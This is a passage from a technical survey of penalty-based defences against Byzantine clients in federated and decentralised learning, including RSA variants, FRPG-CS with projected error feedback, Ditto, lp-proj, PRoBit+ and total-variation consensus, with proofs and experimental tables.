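Sending only signs avoids this problem, because the server reads every entry of a message as +1 or −1. In *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, Zhu and Ling (2022) modified RSA so that each client uploads the signs of the differences between its model and the server's, using one bit per parameter. Honest clients also randomise some of the signs to protect their data. Zhu and Ling call these privacy mechanisms "good-will attacks" because they add to the error in the same way as attackers would.

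Their analysis also removes the need for strongly convex losses. It requires only bounded gradients and weak convexity, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes the loss convex. The proof shows that training approaches points where a smoothed version of the penalised loss is nearly flat. The remaining error in the squared slope is of order λ²b² for b attackers, plus a term for the privacy noise. The proof cannot bound the distance to a single best model, because a weakly convex loss may have many minima. This guarantee is much weaker than RSA's, since a nearly flat point may still be a poor model.

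Zhu and Ling trained small neural networks, including one with about 368,000 parameters for the CIFAR10 image dataset. When the data were heterogeneous and attackers copied an honest client, the sign-based method still worked on CIFAR10 but the geometric median failed. The penalty weight was only 0.002, but with so many parameters each attacker could still exert a pull of Euclidean length about 1.2.

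In 2023 the same two researchers and X. He published C-RSA, which combines signs with sparsification (sending only some of the entries). Xu and colleagues say it keeps a random selection of entries, and they list it among the methods with a convergence guarantee for non-convex losses.

### How compressed messages defeat the cap

In FRPG, clients send real numbers rather than signs. For the softmax classifier on MNIST, with 7,850 parameters and 64 bits per number, each client uploads about 120 MiB in 2,000 rounds. To upload less, clients could send only the largest entries of their pulls, but then the server might never receive the rest.

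Error feedback solves this problem. The server stores a state ĝ_i for each client, its current estimate of that client's pull g_i, and the client keeps an identical copy. Each round, the client compresses the difference g_i − ĝ_i and sends the result, c_i, which the server adds to the state. Anything that one message leaves out remains in the difference, so the client can send it later.

An attacker can use the same mechanism to escape the cap. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the server rejects any increment longer than 0.5. If an attacker sends an increment of exactly that length in the same direction every round, its state has length 1,000 after 2,000 rounds. The server uses the whole state in every update, so limiting the individual messages is not enough. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) reports that naively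 combining compression with robust aggregation can also severely weaken resilience.

Dong restores the cap by limiting the state itself:

ĝ_i ← Π(ĝ_i + c_i).

The projection Π shortens any vector longer than λ√G to that length, keeping its direction, and leaves other vectors unchanged. G is the largest squared slope of the penalty function. For the Huber penalty, G is 1, so every permitted state lies within distance λ of zero, whatever an attacker sends.

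The projection never makes the estimate of an honest client's pull worse, because the true pull lies inside the ball and moving an outside point to the nearest point of the ball brings it closer to every point inside. Honest clients must apply the same projection to their own copies, because shortening a state also changes entries that they did not send. The projection also closes the security gap in FRPG when messages are uncompressed.

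Dong builds two algorithms on this idea. In FRPG-CS, all clients send the same parts of their vectors. The server divides the 7,850 entries into 157 rows of 50, and each client reports the squared length of each row of its difference as a score for that row's importance. The server caps these scores and takes a trimmed mean for each row. It then requests the 13 rows with the highest trimmed means and 3 more chosen at random from the other 144. Including the scores, each client sends 957 numbers per round, about 12% of the full vector.

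The three random rows protect against attackers, who can falsify their reports. Without these rows, an honest client's most important row might never be selected. Each unranked row has at least a 3 in 144 chance of selection per round, however much the attackers manipulate the ranking.

In the other algorithm, LAG-FRPG, a client sends its full difference only when the squared length exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Otherwise it sends nothing and the server leaves its state unchanged. In runs of 20,000 rounds, clients uploaded in about 22% of rounds on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST, and less often towards the end.

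### An error floor set by the server's own term

Dong measures the error by D, the expected gap between the penalised loss of the current models and its minimum. If every loss is smooth and strongly convex, then in the long run

D ≤ λ²B²G/δ0.

B is the number of attackers, λ is the penalty weight, and λ²G is the largest possible squared length of one attacker's state. As before, δ0 is the strong convexity constant of f_0.

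The floor arises in the same way as RSA's. Together, the attackers can exert a force of at most F = λB√G. In each round, training removes a share β of the error bound and the attackers add about βF²/δ0, so the two effects balance when the bound is D = F²/δ0.

Compression does not raise this floor. The models change more and more slowly during training, so the stored states catch up with the honest clients' pulls. The compression error falls as ln K/K², faster than the optimisation error's 1/K, but its constant can be large. If each message removes on average at least a share γ of the squared difference, the bound grows with (1 − γ)/γ². For the 13 ranked and 3 random rows, γ is 3/144 and this factor is 2,256. If all 16 rows were random, γ would be 16/157 and the factor about 86.

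The floor depends on δ0 alone, even though the honest clients' losses are also strongly convex. Once an honest client's model is more than μ away from the server's, its pull on the server's model stops growing, even if attackers push the server's model further away. In the worst case, every honest client has reached this limit, and only the pull from f_0 keeps growing as attackers push the server's model further.

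An attack's actual effect can be much smaller than that worst case. In the earlier four-client example, with λ = 4/3 and a very small μ, the floor is 16/9, but the attacker can raise the penalised loss by only about 2/9. The server and all three honest clients move together in this example, so their combined curvature is four times that of f_0.

The dependence on f_0 matters because that term is usually a weak ridge penalty. Doubling its weight halves the floor, but it also pulls the consensus optimum towards zero, which may make that optimum a worse model. With ten times as many clients and the same share of attackers, the floor becomes 100 times higher, while the honest clients' total loss grows only about tenfold. To keep the floor in proportion to that loss, the ridge term would have to grow with the number of clients.

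For Dong's main settings (λ = 0.5, B = 2 and δ0 = 0.1), the floor is 10. An untrained model has a total loss of about 23 over the ten honest clients, while trained models ended with a penalised loss between 6 and 7. So the bound guarantees some learning, but much less than the experiments achieved. For the 2020 experiments (λ = 1.6, four attackers and δ0 = 0.003), the same formula gives a floor of more than 13,000.

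### Penalties and robust aggregation under the Min-Max attack

The Min-Max results given earlier for RSA and three robust aggregation rules come from a larger comparison, in which Dong tested twelve methods with 10 honest clients and 2 attackers. Dong divided each class very unevenly among the clients, using a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter of 0.3. Each method trained for 2,000 rounds on 20 random seeds, and all methods used the same data split and batches. Dong chose the settings on validation data, without an attack and under two attacks other than Min-Max.

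The table gives mean test accuracy in percent. Projected FRPG uses the new projection but sends complete vectors.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Min-Max | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRPG-CS | 88.60 | 88.46 | 78.48 | 78.38 |
| Projected FRPG | 88.68 | 85.97 | 78.49 | 73.99 |
| RSA, Euclidean norm | 88.49 | 85.81 | 78.18 | 73.68 |
| Geometric median | 88.92 | 84.89 | 79.51 | 74.68 |
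| Trimmed mean | 89.40 | 81.10 | 76.84 | 70.30 |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 89.65 | 81.41 | 80.75 | 67.76 |

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) introduced Byz-EF21-SGDM, in which clients send compressed updates to a running average of their gradients. In Dong's version, the server keeps a state for each client and takes the trimmed mean of these states. This method was the most accurate without an attack, but under attack its accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on MNIST and 13 on Fashion-MNIST. FRPG-CS lost less than 0.2 points on either dataset.

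When clients sent complete messages, projected FRPG and RSA both stayed within about one point of the geometric median under attack and beat the trimmed mean by 3 to 5 points. The much larger lead of FRPG-CS appeared only when clients sent part of each vector. These results therefore do not show that penalties are generally better than robust aggregation.

Dong examined this in a further comparison that used the same λ, μ and step sizes for every message format. Under attack on MNIST, accuracy was 85.98% with complete messages, 88.46% with the shared rows of FRPG-CS, and 88.29% with 16 rows chosen entirely at random. Ranking the rows therefore contributed little. The theory does not explain the advantage of partial messages either, since the error floor is the same for all formats.

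A likely explanation is that partial messages also hampered the attackers. The Min-Max rule calculates a new target from the honest vectors in every round, but under FRPG-CS an attacker can change only 16 of its 157 rows at a time, so its state lags behind the target. On MNIST the attack raised the final penalised loss from 6.19 to 6.77 with complete messages. With FRPG-CS the loss was slightly lower with the attack (6.40) than without it (6.47). Dong cautions that the attack may not be equally strong against every method. Attacks designed for a particular protocol, which Dong leaves to future work, might narrow the gap.

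The projection made no visible difference under Min-Max, whose messages stay close to the honest ones. It was essential when each attacker sent −10 times the average honest vector. Over five seeds on MNIST, FRPG-CS then reached 86.95% accuracy with the projection and 2.97% without it. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 79.25% and 6.74%. Without the projection, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing because the ten honest vectors summed to 10 times their average and the two attackers' vectors to −20 times that average, so the server moved in the wrong direction. Error feedback also mattered, as FRPG-CS reached only 35.95% on MNIST under Min-Max without it.

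The experiments also support the case for acceleration once the server enforces the cap. An upload limit of 8 MiB per client allows about 133 rounds of complete messages. Within this limit and under attack, projected FRPG reached 85.51% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 79.80% for RSA. The FRPG result was nearly as high as RSA's after 2,000 rounds.

Over 2,000 rounds, compression cut each client's uploads from 119.78 to 14.60 MiB. The server still sent the whole model every round, so the total traffic of FRPG-CS was 134.51 MiB per client. LFRPG, which communicated once every 20 steps, used 11.98 MiB in total but was about three points less accurate on MNIST under attack.

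### The measured model bias

As with RSA, a penalty weight below the consensus threshold λ0 can bias the model even without an attack, and a sharper Huber penalty may not remove that bias. Dong gives an example with f_0 = ½x², one honest client with loss ½(x − 4)², and λ = 1. The consensus optimum is 2, but the server settles at 1 and the client at 3 for every μ below 2.

To measure this bias on real data, Dong solved both problems almost exactly, using all the honest clients' data. The table shows the range over five data splits with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. A concentration of 0.3 means strong heterogeneity and 10 means mild.

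| Dataset | Concentration | Distance from the consensus optimum |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.339 to 0.621 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.023 to 0.035 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.531 to 0.945 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.027 to 0.050 |

Strong heterogeneity made the bias more than ten times as large. A weight of 0.5 was too small for such data, because λ0 lay between 1.047 and 1.683 on MNIST and between 2.088 and 4.536 on Fashion-MNIST. Raising the weight to λ0 would have removed the bias except for a remainder that vanishes as μ shrinks. But the error floor grows with λ², so it would have been about 4 to 11 times as high on MNIST, and 17 to 82 times as high on Fashion-MNIST, as with a weight of 0.5.

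The tuning procedure nevertheless chose 0.5 for FRPG-CS, which suggests that some bias was worth accepting. The bias may have lowered accuracy without an attack, where RSA, FRPG-CS and projected FRPG all scored 1.0 to 2.6 points below Byz-EF21-SGDM, but the methods differ in other ways that could contribute to the gap. A server cannot measure the bias during training because the calculation requires the honest clients' full data. In the strongly heterogeneous cases, even Dong's best computable upper limits were at least 20 times the largest measured distances.

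Dong notes that the proofs require strongly convex losses, a trusted server and reliable connections, and that the experiments cover only linear models on two image datasets. Each honest client's own loss must be strongly convex, so a client with too little data to determine its own model needs a ridge term. These conditions still cover some practical tasks, such as training a final linear layer on a frozen pretrained network.

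## Penalties that protect a client's own model, 2021 to 2026

RSA and FRPG aim for one good model for everyone, so any remaining gap between a client's model and the server's counts as an error. A client that only needs good predictions on its own data may benefit from keeping some of that gap. Personalised federated learning therefore gives each client its own model and uses the shared model to help train it. A penalty still links the two, but it now protects the client's model instead of the server's.

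### Ditto's two models

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed a method of this kind as a defence against attacks and published it at a conference in 2021. Each client i chooses its personal model x_i to

minimise f_i(x_i) + (λ/2)‖x_i − x_0‖²,

where x_0 is the shared model that minimises the average loss of all clients. As before, λ = 0 means training alone.

The server and the clients train x_0 by federated averaging. In each round, every selected client also takes several steps on its personal model, which never leaves the device:

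x_i ← x_i − η[∇f_i(x_i) + λ(x_i − x_0)].

Here η is the step size. Ditto needs no more communication than federated averaging, but each client computes more and stores a second model between rounds.

Ditto's penalty does not affect how the server updates the shared model. RSA's server adds up client contributions of limited size, but Ditto's server averages whatever it receives, so a single attacker can still move the shared model anywhere. A client can protect its own model only by using a small λ.

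### What a false shared model does to a client

Suppose a client's loss is ½(x − a)², so its own data favour the value a, and attackers have moved the shared model to z. The client's optimum satisfies

(x − a) + λ(x − z) = 0,

x = (a + λz)/(1 + λ).

The false model z shifts the client's model by λ/(1 + λ) times the distance between a and z. For any fixed λ above zero, this shift grows without limit as the attackers move z further from a. With the norm penalty λ|x − z|, the shift is at most λ.

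A small λ makes the client's model less accurate when the shared model is honest. In the table, 3 fits the client's few examples best, but 4 is best for future data. The honest shared model is at 4 and the false one is at −97.

| λ | Squared penalty, honest shared model | Squared penalty, false shared model | Norm penalty, honest shared model | Norm penalty, false shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
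| 0.01 | 3.01 | 2.01 | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.09 | −6.09 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | −47 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.91 | −87.9 | 4 | −7 |

A client that uses the squared penalty can be safe from this attack only if it learns almost nothing from an honest shared model, whereas the norm penalty with λ = 1 lets it learn everything the honest model offers and limits its loss from the false model to 1.

Ditto's clients try to avoid the problem by choosing λ with validation data, which are examples held back from training. If the shared model is corrupted, a large λ gives poor accuracy on those examples. In the experiments, clients with enough validation data chose among 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under strong attacks and among 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. Clients with very little used a fixed 0.1 or 1. Li, Hu and colleagues assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong, which a real client might not know.

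A client can also train a personal model without an honest majority. The impossibility proof described earlier concerns the optimum of all honest clients together. A client training its own model can measure its own loss, and can fall back on training alone even if every other client is an attacker.

### Robustness and fairness together

Ditto also aims for fairness, meaning that accuracy should vary little between honest clients. Fairness and robustness conflict when all clients share a single model. Robust aggregation discounts clients with unusual data, whereas fair training methods give more weight to clients with high losses, which may include attackers. Both problems arise because one model has to serve clients with different data, so personal models should ease both.

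Li, Hu and colleagues proved this for a simple estimation problem. Each of K clients estimates its own number from n observations with noise variance σ². The honest clients' numbers vary around a common centre with variance τ², and those of the K_a attackers vary around the same centre with a larger variance τ_a². The best penalty weight is

λ* = (σ²/n) · K / [Kτ² + K_a(τ_a² − τ²)/(K − 1)].

This value gives honest clients both the lowest average error and the most even errors. For 100 clients with σ²/n = τ² = 1, it is 1 if nobody attacks. Twenty attackers lower it to 0.83 if their standard deviation is 10, and to about 0.05 if it is 100. However, these attackers are much milder than Byzantine clients because they scatter at random around the honest centre instead of all pushing in the most harmful direction.

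The experiments used stronger attacks. Attackers either trained on false labels or enlarged their malicious updates so that they dominated the average. The table gives average test accuracy on honest clients, in percent, for Fashion-MNIST and for FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. TERM is a method for fair training.

| Dataset and attack | One shared model | Training alone | TERM | Ditto |
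|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 91.1 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% with false labels | 75.3 | 87.9 | 54.7 | 90.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% with enlarged updates | 27.5 | 87.6 | 13.1 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4 | 62.8 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST, 80% with false labels | 57.4 | 60.7 | 47.8 | 67.2 |
| FEMNIST, 20% with enlarged updates | 31.4 | 62.0 | 29.9 | 61.3 |

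Ditto did well against false labels, even when four fifths of the clients were attackers. Against enlarged updates, its accuracy was slightly below what clients achieved by training alone, so they gained nothing from collaborating. On FEMNIST, they lost the 20-point advantage that Ditto had over training alone when nobody attacked.

Accuracy also varied less between clients with Ditto than with the shared model. Without an attack, the standard deviation was 6 percentage points rather than 8 on Fashion-MNIST, and 9 rather than 11 on FEMNIST.

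Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 points more accurate than the strongest robust method that trained a single model. Ditto was already 3 points ahead of the shared model without an attack, so some of that lead does not come from defence. The penalty is also not essential. In plain fine-tuning, each client continues to train the finished shared model on its own data, without a penalty. When half the clients had false labels, fine-tuning matched Ditto's accuracy of 72.1% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, but on FEMNIST it reached 73.4% against Ditto's 76.7%.

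Training the shared and personal models together gave better results against enlarged updates than finishing the shared model first and then fitting the personal models to it with the same penalty. Li, Hu and colleagues suggest that personal models benefit from the shared model early in training, before attackers have ruined it.

### lp-proj and a capped pull on the client

Lin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness*, reduced the shared model's influence in another way. In their method, lp-proj, clients share only a short summary of their models. A fixed random matrix P converts a client's parameters into a much shorter vector, often less than a hundredth as long, and the server keeps a shared vector w of that length. The penalty is

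(λ/p)‖w − Px_i‖_p^p,

which is half the squared distance for p = 2 and the ℓ1 norm for p = 1. Each client alternately fits its personal model x_i and moves its copy of w towards Px_i. It then returns the copy, and the server averages the copies it receives.

Because the server averages what clients send, attackers can still move w anywhere. But a false w does not pull a client's model in the directions that P does not measure, which make up most of the model. If p = 1, the pull in the remaining directions is capped. So lp-proj with p = 1 uses a norm penalty to protect clients but leaves the shared vector exposed, whereas RSA also caps the pull of each client on the shared model.

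Tests on the CIFAR image dataset show how much the cap matters. Attackers reversed the signs of their messages and scaled them by a random factor. Once attackers made up more than 20% of clients, only lp-proj with p = 1, RSA and Krum still worked. Ditto and lp-proj with p = 2, which both use squared penalties, failed to produce a usable model. At 80% attackers, only lp-proj with p = 1 and RSA, the two methods with norm penalties, reached the desired accuracy. RSA probably still worked without an honest majority because each honest client kept its own model, protected by the same cap.

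The convergence theory does not cover the most robust version. Lin and colleagues proved convergence only for p = 2. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) later extended the result to strongly convex losses in *A Random Projection Approach to Personalized Federated Learning*.

Lin and colleagues also compared the squared version with Ditto on a linear regression problem under attack. They proved that lp-proj has the lower error once λ exceeds roughly twice its best value. But in that problem, lp-proj gives the same answer as Ditto in the shared directions and the same answer as training alone in all others, so it can beat Ditto only when training alone would beat both. Its benefit is that a badly chosen λ does less harm, which is useful because the best λ can be tiny. In an example with 20 attackers among 100 clients, it was below 0.001.

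The short messages greatly reduce communication. To reach 70% accuracy on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, lp-proj with p = 1 used about 175 kilobytes, compared with 231 megabytes for the best competing method. The comparison favours personal models, because a client can learn from its own data without communicating.

### How much collaboration is best under attack

A client that cannot trust the shared model completely still has to decide how far to rely on it. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied this choice for clients that minimise a mixture of losses,

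(1 − c) × own loss + c × average loss of the honest clients.

The collaboration level c ranges from 0 (training alone) to 1 (full collaboration). For the squared loss in the earlier example, a penalty weight λ has the same effect as c = λ/(1 + λ), because the client's optimum is then (1 − c)a + cz.

Clients cannot compute the honest average exactly, so they estimate it by robust aggregation. Let κ be the aggregation rule's worst-case ratio of squared error to honest spread, as introduced earlier. If each client wants to estimate its own mean, the level that minimises the proven error bound is

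c* = A / [(1 + κ)A + D² + κΔ²].

A is essentially the variance of the client's own estimate, D is the distance between its true mean and the honest average, and Δ² is the average of D² over honest clients. Collaboration helps most when a client has noisy data and resembles the others. For a typical client, with D² = Δ², the formula simplifies to A/(A + Δ²) divided by 1 + κ, so attackers reduce the best level by a factor that depends only on κ.

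Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues simulated 600 clients with 20 observations each, a noise standard deviation of 15 and a standard deviation of 2 between clients' means. With κ = f/(n − 2f), where f of the n clients are attackers, the formula gives these values for a typical client:

| Attackers among 600 clients | Best collaboration level c | Equivalent penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 2.8 |
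| 50 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

The best levels in the simulations followed a similar trend. Even when 150 attackers made up a quarter of the clients, collaborating at the best level halved the error compared with training alone.

This result depends on robust aggregation. Plain averaging has no finite κ, and c* falls to zero as κ grows. So if attackers can send anything and the shared model is built by plain averaging, a client using a squared penalty cannot choose a safe positive λ in advance.

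For classification with two classes, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues derived an approximation that ignores constants and logarithms:

c* ≈ [√(V/m) − Φ] / [(f/n)G²], cut off at 0 and 1.

Here V measures the complexity of the family of models, m is the number of examples per client, Φ is the difference between the client's data distribution and the honest average, and G² bounds how much the honest clients' gradients differ. If Φ exceeds √(V/m), the client should train alone whether or not anyone attacks. Below that threshold, collaboration helps, but the best level of collaboration falls as the number of attackers or the variation among honest clients increases.

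Tests with 20 clients on MNIST and on a dataset of phishing websites were consistent with this. With 3 or 6 attackers and little local data, an intermediate level of collaboration worked best on MNIST. With 9 attackers, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy despite a modern robust aggregation rule.

The algorithm behind these results needs a lot of computation and communication, because every client requests gradients from all the others at its own personal model. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues leave less demanding schemes, including penalties, to future work. Their formula for estimating means also applies to Ditto's penalty when the losses are squared, but their classification formula is not a rule for setting Ditto's λ.

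### Defending the shared model as well

A better shared model lets clients use a larger λ safely, and a new client without data has no other model to use. Ditto's shared model can be improved by replacing the server's average with any robust aggregation rule. In a separate comparison on FEMNIST, Li, Hu and colleagues had the server clip long updates before averaging. When 10% of clients sent enlarged updates, clipping alone reached 79.5% accuracy, Ditto alone 69.5% and the combination 81.3%. When 20% did so, clipping alone fell to 6.1%, but the combination reached 67.2%. Adding clipping improved Ditto in five of the six cases they report and lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points in the other.

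PRoBit+, which Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025) introduced in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, limits attackers through the format of the messages. Each client trains a personal model with the same squared penalty as Ditto, and computes the difference δ between that model and the shared one. For each parameter it then sends a single random bit, which is

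+1 with probability (b + δ)/(2b), and −1 otherwise.

The number b must be at least as large as any honest client's difference. If b = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the client sends +1 with probability 0.6. The server multiplies the average of the bits by b and adds the result to its model. If all clients are honest, this result equals the average difference in expectation, and its random error shrinks as more clients take part. The signs in Zhu and Ling's version of RSA, by contrast, carry no information about the size of a difference.

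An attacker can send only +1 or −1, so attackers who make up a share β of clients can shift the expected update of a parameter by at most 2βb per round. This shift can still be larger than the honest signal. Suppose every honest client has δ = 0.02, b is 0.1, and 20% of clients are attackers who always send −1. The expected update is 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.004, so the shared model moves in the wrong direction. Adding clients does not reduce the shift if the share of attackers stays the same.

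A larger b makes the bits more random, which reveals less about each client's data but gives attackers more influence. Lan and colleagues proved a convergence bound for non-convex losses with an error floor that grows with the share of attackers and with the margin between b and the honest updates. In their experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, PRoBit+ nearly matched full-precision federated averaging when there were no attackers and beat earlier one-bit methods under attack.

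*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) also combines personal models with a defence at the server. The defence is robust aggregation based on the Huber function, with a threshold that adapts during training.

Toso and colleagues instead divide each model into a shared representation, which converts inputs into features, and a private final linear layer, or head, which turns those features into predictions. In every round, clients first fit their heads and then send gradients for the representation to the server, which combines them by robust aggregation.

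This division can remove the error floor caused by heterogeneity. If one representation suits all honest clients once each has its own head, their gradients for the representation nearly agree as training approaches it. Robust aggregation then works well, and the remaining error shrinks with more training rounds and more examples per client. This result is covered by the exception to Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound mentioned earlier. But such a representation must exist, and the guarantee of recovering it relies on conditions that hold only near the true representation. A penalty such as Ditto's doesn't require dividing the model and still lets clients differ in every parameter.

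## Penalties on networks without a server, 2013 to 2020

Every method described so far relies on a server that follows the protocol. Penalties for networks without a server are older than RSA and were first used on a simpler problem than training a model. Each node holds one number, and the nodes must compute the average of these numbers by exchanging messages with their neighbours. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz, 2013) used a total variation penalty to protect this process from unreliable nodes. A first version appeared at a conference in October 2012 as *Robust Average Consensus using Total Variation Gossip Algorithm*, and the full work appeared in a journal as *Robust Distributed Consensus Using Total Variation* (2016).

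### How one node can capture a network

The usual way to find an average without a server is gossip. In each round, every node replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. If all nodes cooperate and the weights are suitable, every node ends up with the average of the starting numbers.

A single stubborn node, which sends the same number in every round, can defeat this procedure. Suppose two honest nodes start at 0, a stubborn node stays at 12, and all three are linked. If each honest node averages the three numbers, both move to 4, then 6.67, then 8.44, and gradually approach 12. Ben-Ameur and colleagues proved that in any such network the final values depend only on the stubborn nodes, as long as a path leads from every honest node to at least one of them. If several stubborn nodes hold different numbers, the honest nodes end up between the lowest and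 highest of these, usually at values that differ from one another.

Gossip fails because honest nodes gradually forget the numbers they started with, while the stubborn node keeps repeating its own. The remedy is to bring the starting numbers back in every round. Each node i therefore gets a loss that pulls it towards its starting number a_i, and the network solves

minimise Σ ½(x_i − a_i)² + λ Σ |x_i − x_j|,

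where the second sum runs over all links. As in RSA, the penalty replaces a strict requirement that all nodes agree.

### Why absolute differences lead towards a median

Subgradient descent on this objective gives each node a simple rule. With step size γ,

x_i ← x_i + γ[a_i − x_i + λ(u_i − l_i)],

where u_i is the number of neighbours whose value is higher than the node's own and l_i is the number whose value is lower. The rule counts neighbours and ignores how far away they are. Without the loss, a node would stop moving once it had as many neighbours above it as below it, which is the median of their values.

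The network can still find the average. Two linked honest nodes pull each other with equal and opposite forces, so the penalty by itself never changes the average of the honest values. Only the losses can change that average, and their pulls add up to zero when all nodes hold the average of the starting numbers. An attacker breaks this balance because it pulls its neighbours without moving in return.

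A network can also look for the median of the starting numbers by using the loss |x_i − a_i| instead of the squared loss. The required penalty weight then depends only on the graph and not on the data, because the slope of each honest node's loss is at most 1 in absolute value. For 99 nodes that are all linked to one another, any λ above 0.02 is enough. The drawback, as with any median, is that an honest node with unusual data has little influence on the result.

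### Conditions on the graph

For the average, the penalty must be strong enough to make nodes with different starting numbers agree. Ben-Ameur and colleagues proved that the penalised solution is the true average at every node if and only if no group of nodes has an average too far from that of the whole network. For each group, the gap must be no larger than λ times the number of links that leave the group, divided by the number of nodes in it.

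λ therefore has to be large if a poorly connected group starts out disagreeing with the rest of the network. Suppose five of ten nodes hold 0 and the other five hold 2. If all ten are linked to one another, a λ of 0.2 is enough. If they form a line with the zeros at one end, only one link joins the two halves, and λ must be at least 5. The same condition applies to general convex losses, with the slopes of the losses at the consensus optimum replacing the deviations from the average.

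Ten nodes form more than a thousand groups, so checking every group soon becomes impossible as the network grows. The 2013 paper gives an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient λ by solving a series of maximum-flow problems, at most one for each link. The algorithm needs every node's starting number, and no single node has them all. However, knowing a range that contains all the numbers is enough to choose a safe λ in advance.

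In a simulation with 99 nodes, all linked and all honest, the smallest penalty weight λ sufficient for agreement was 0.0130. The nodes agreed on the average with λ = 0.05, but with λ = 0.005 their disagreement stopped shrinking after about 200 rounds.

Subgradient descent can be slow. When the 99 nodes in the simulation searched for the median, it had not converged after 2,000 rounds, while a second algorithm, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), took about 350. In the ADMM algorithm, each node keeps a private running total of its past differences from each neighbour and caps the total at ±2λ/ρ, where ρ is a setting of the algorithm. Without that limit, a stubborn neighbour could build up unlimited influence. Dong's projection of the server's stored states, described earlier, guards against the same build-up.

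### What the early results proved about attackers

Ben-Ameur and colleagues calculated the damage for one arrangement, in which s stubborn nodes all send the same number a and each has a link to every honest node. Let m be the average of the honest starting numbers, and let λ be large enough for the honest nodes to agree among themselves. They then settle

- at a, if a is within λs of m;
- at m + λs, if a is higher than that;
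- at m − λs, if a is lower than that.

Each of the s stubborn nodes pulls every honest node with a force of λ. The honest node's own loss pulls back with a force equal to the distance it has moved, so the forces balance after a shift of λs. The attackers can choose any result within that distance.

The 2012 paper tested this prediction on a network of 19 honest nodes and one stubborn node, all linked, with λ = 0.04. The honest nodes' average was 0.64.

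| Number sent by the stubborn node | Number on which the honest nodes agreed |
|---|---|
| −1,000,000,000 | 0.60 |
| −10 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.68 |

These attackers are much weaker than Byzantine ones because they never change their message and all send the same number along every link. For other arrangements, Ben-Ameur and colleagues showed which problem the honest nodes end up solving, but did not think they could find a general formula for its solution. They studied the rest through simulations, which used only fully linked networks with a single stubborn node.

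*Robust decentralized dynamic optimization at presence of malfunctioning agents* (Xu, Li and Ling, 2018) extended the penalty from fixed losses to losses that change over time. Like the earlier work, it requires every node to compute the exact gradient of its loss in each round, which is impractical when a node holds many training examples.

### From numbers to trained models

In 2020 Jie Peng, Weiyu Li and Qing Ling, the last of whom had also worked on RSA, adapted the penalty to machine learning with random batches. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, restate the method under the name DRSA, short for decentralised RSA. Each node now holds a whole model x_i, and the honest nodes aim to

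minimise Σ f_i(x_i) + λ Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖₁,

where the second sum runs over the links between honest nodes. No server exists, so neither this formula nor the definition of the consensus optimum x* has a separate term f_0.

In each round, every node sends its model to all its neighbours and then updates it:

x_i ← x_i − α[g_i + λ Σ sign(x_i − x_j) + λ Σ sign(x_i − z_j)].

As before, g_i is the gradient on a random batch and α is the step size. The first sum runs over the node's honest neighbours and the second over its attacking neighbours, where z_j is whatever attacker j sends. Like RSA's server, a node adds up all the signs, so each attacker can change an entry of the node's direction by at most λ.

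*Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2021) criticises RSA because the sign function lets slightly altered messages bias training considerably. The same applies here, so an attacker's message that differs from a node's model by a tiny amount in every parameter, always in the harmful direction, shifts the model as much as an extreme message would and is difficult to detect.

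The method requires the honest nodes to remain connected after all attackers and their links are removed. An honest node whose neighbours are all attackers can do no better than train alone. If the nodes form a line, a single attacker anywhere but at the ends breaks the condition, because it separates the honest nodes on its left from those on its right.

The condition holds in the following example. Three honest nodes in a line have the losses ½x², ½(x − 3)² and ½(x − 6)², so the consensus optimum is 3. An attacker is linked only to the first node. The table gives the final values of the three honest nodes, in order.

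| λ | No attack | Attacker pulls down | Attacker pulls up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 12 | 3, 3, 3 | −1, −1, −1 | 7, 7, 7 |

The first node has one honest and one attacking neighbour. When the attacker pulls down, the two neighbours' pulls cancel and the node stays at 0, where it would be if it trained alone. Raising λ from 3 to 6 does not help, because it strengthens both pulls equally. It also spreads the attack to the other two nodes, which have no link to the attacker. The first node no longer moves towards its honest neighbour, so it pulls both of them down.

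### The threshold depends on the shape of the network

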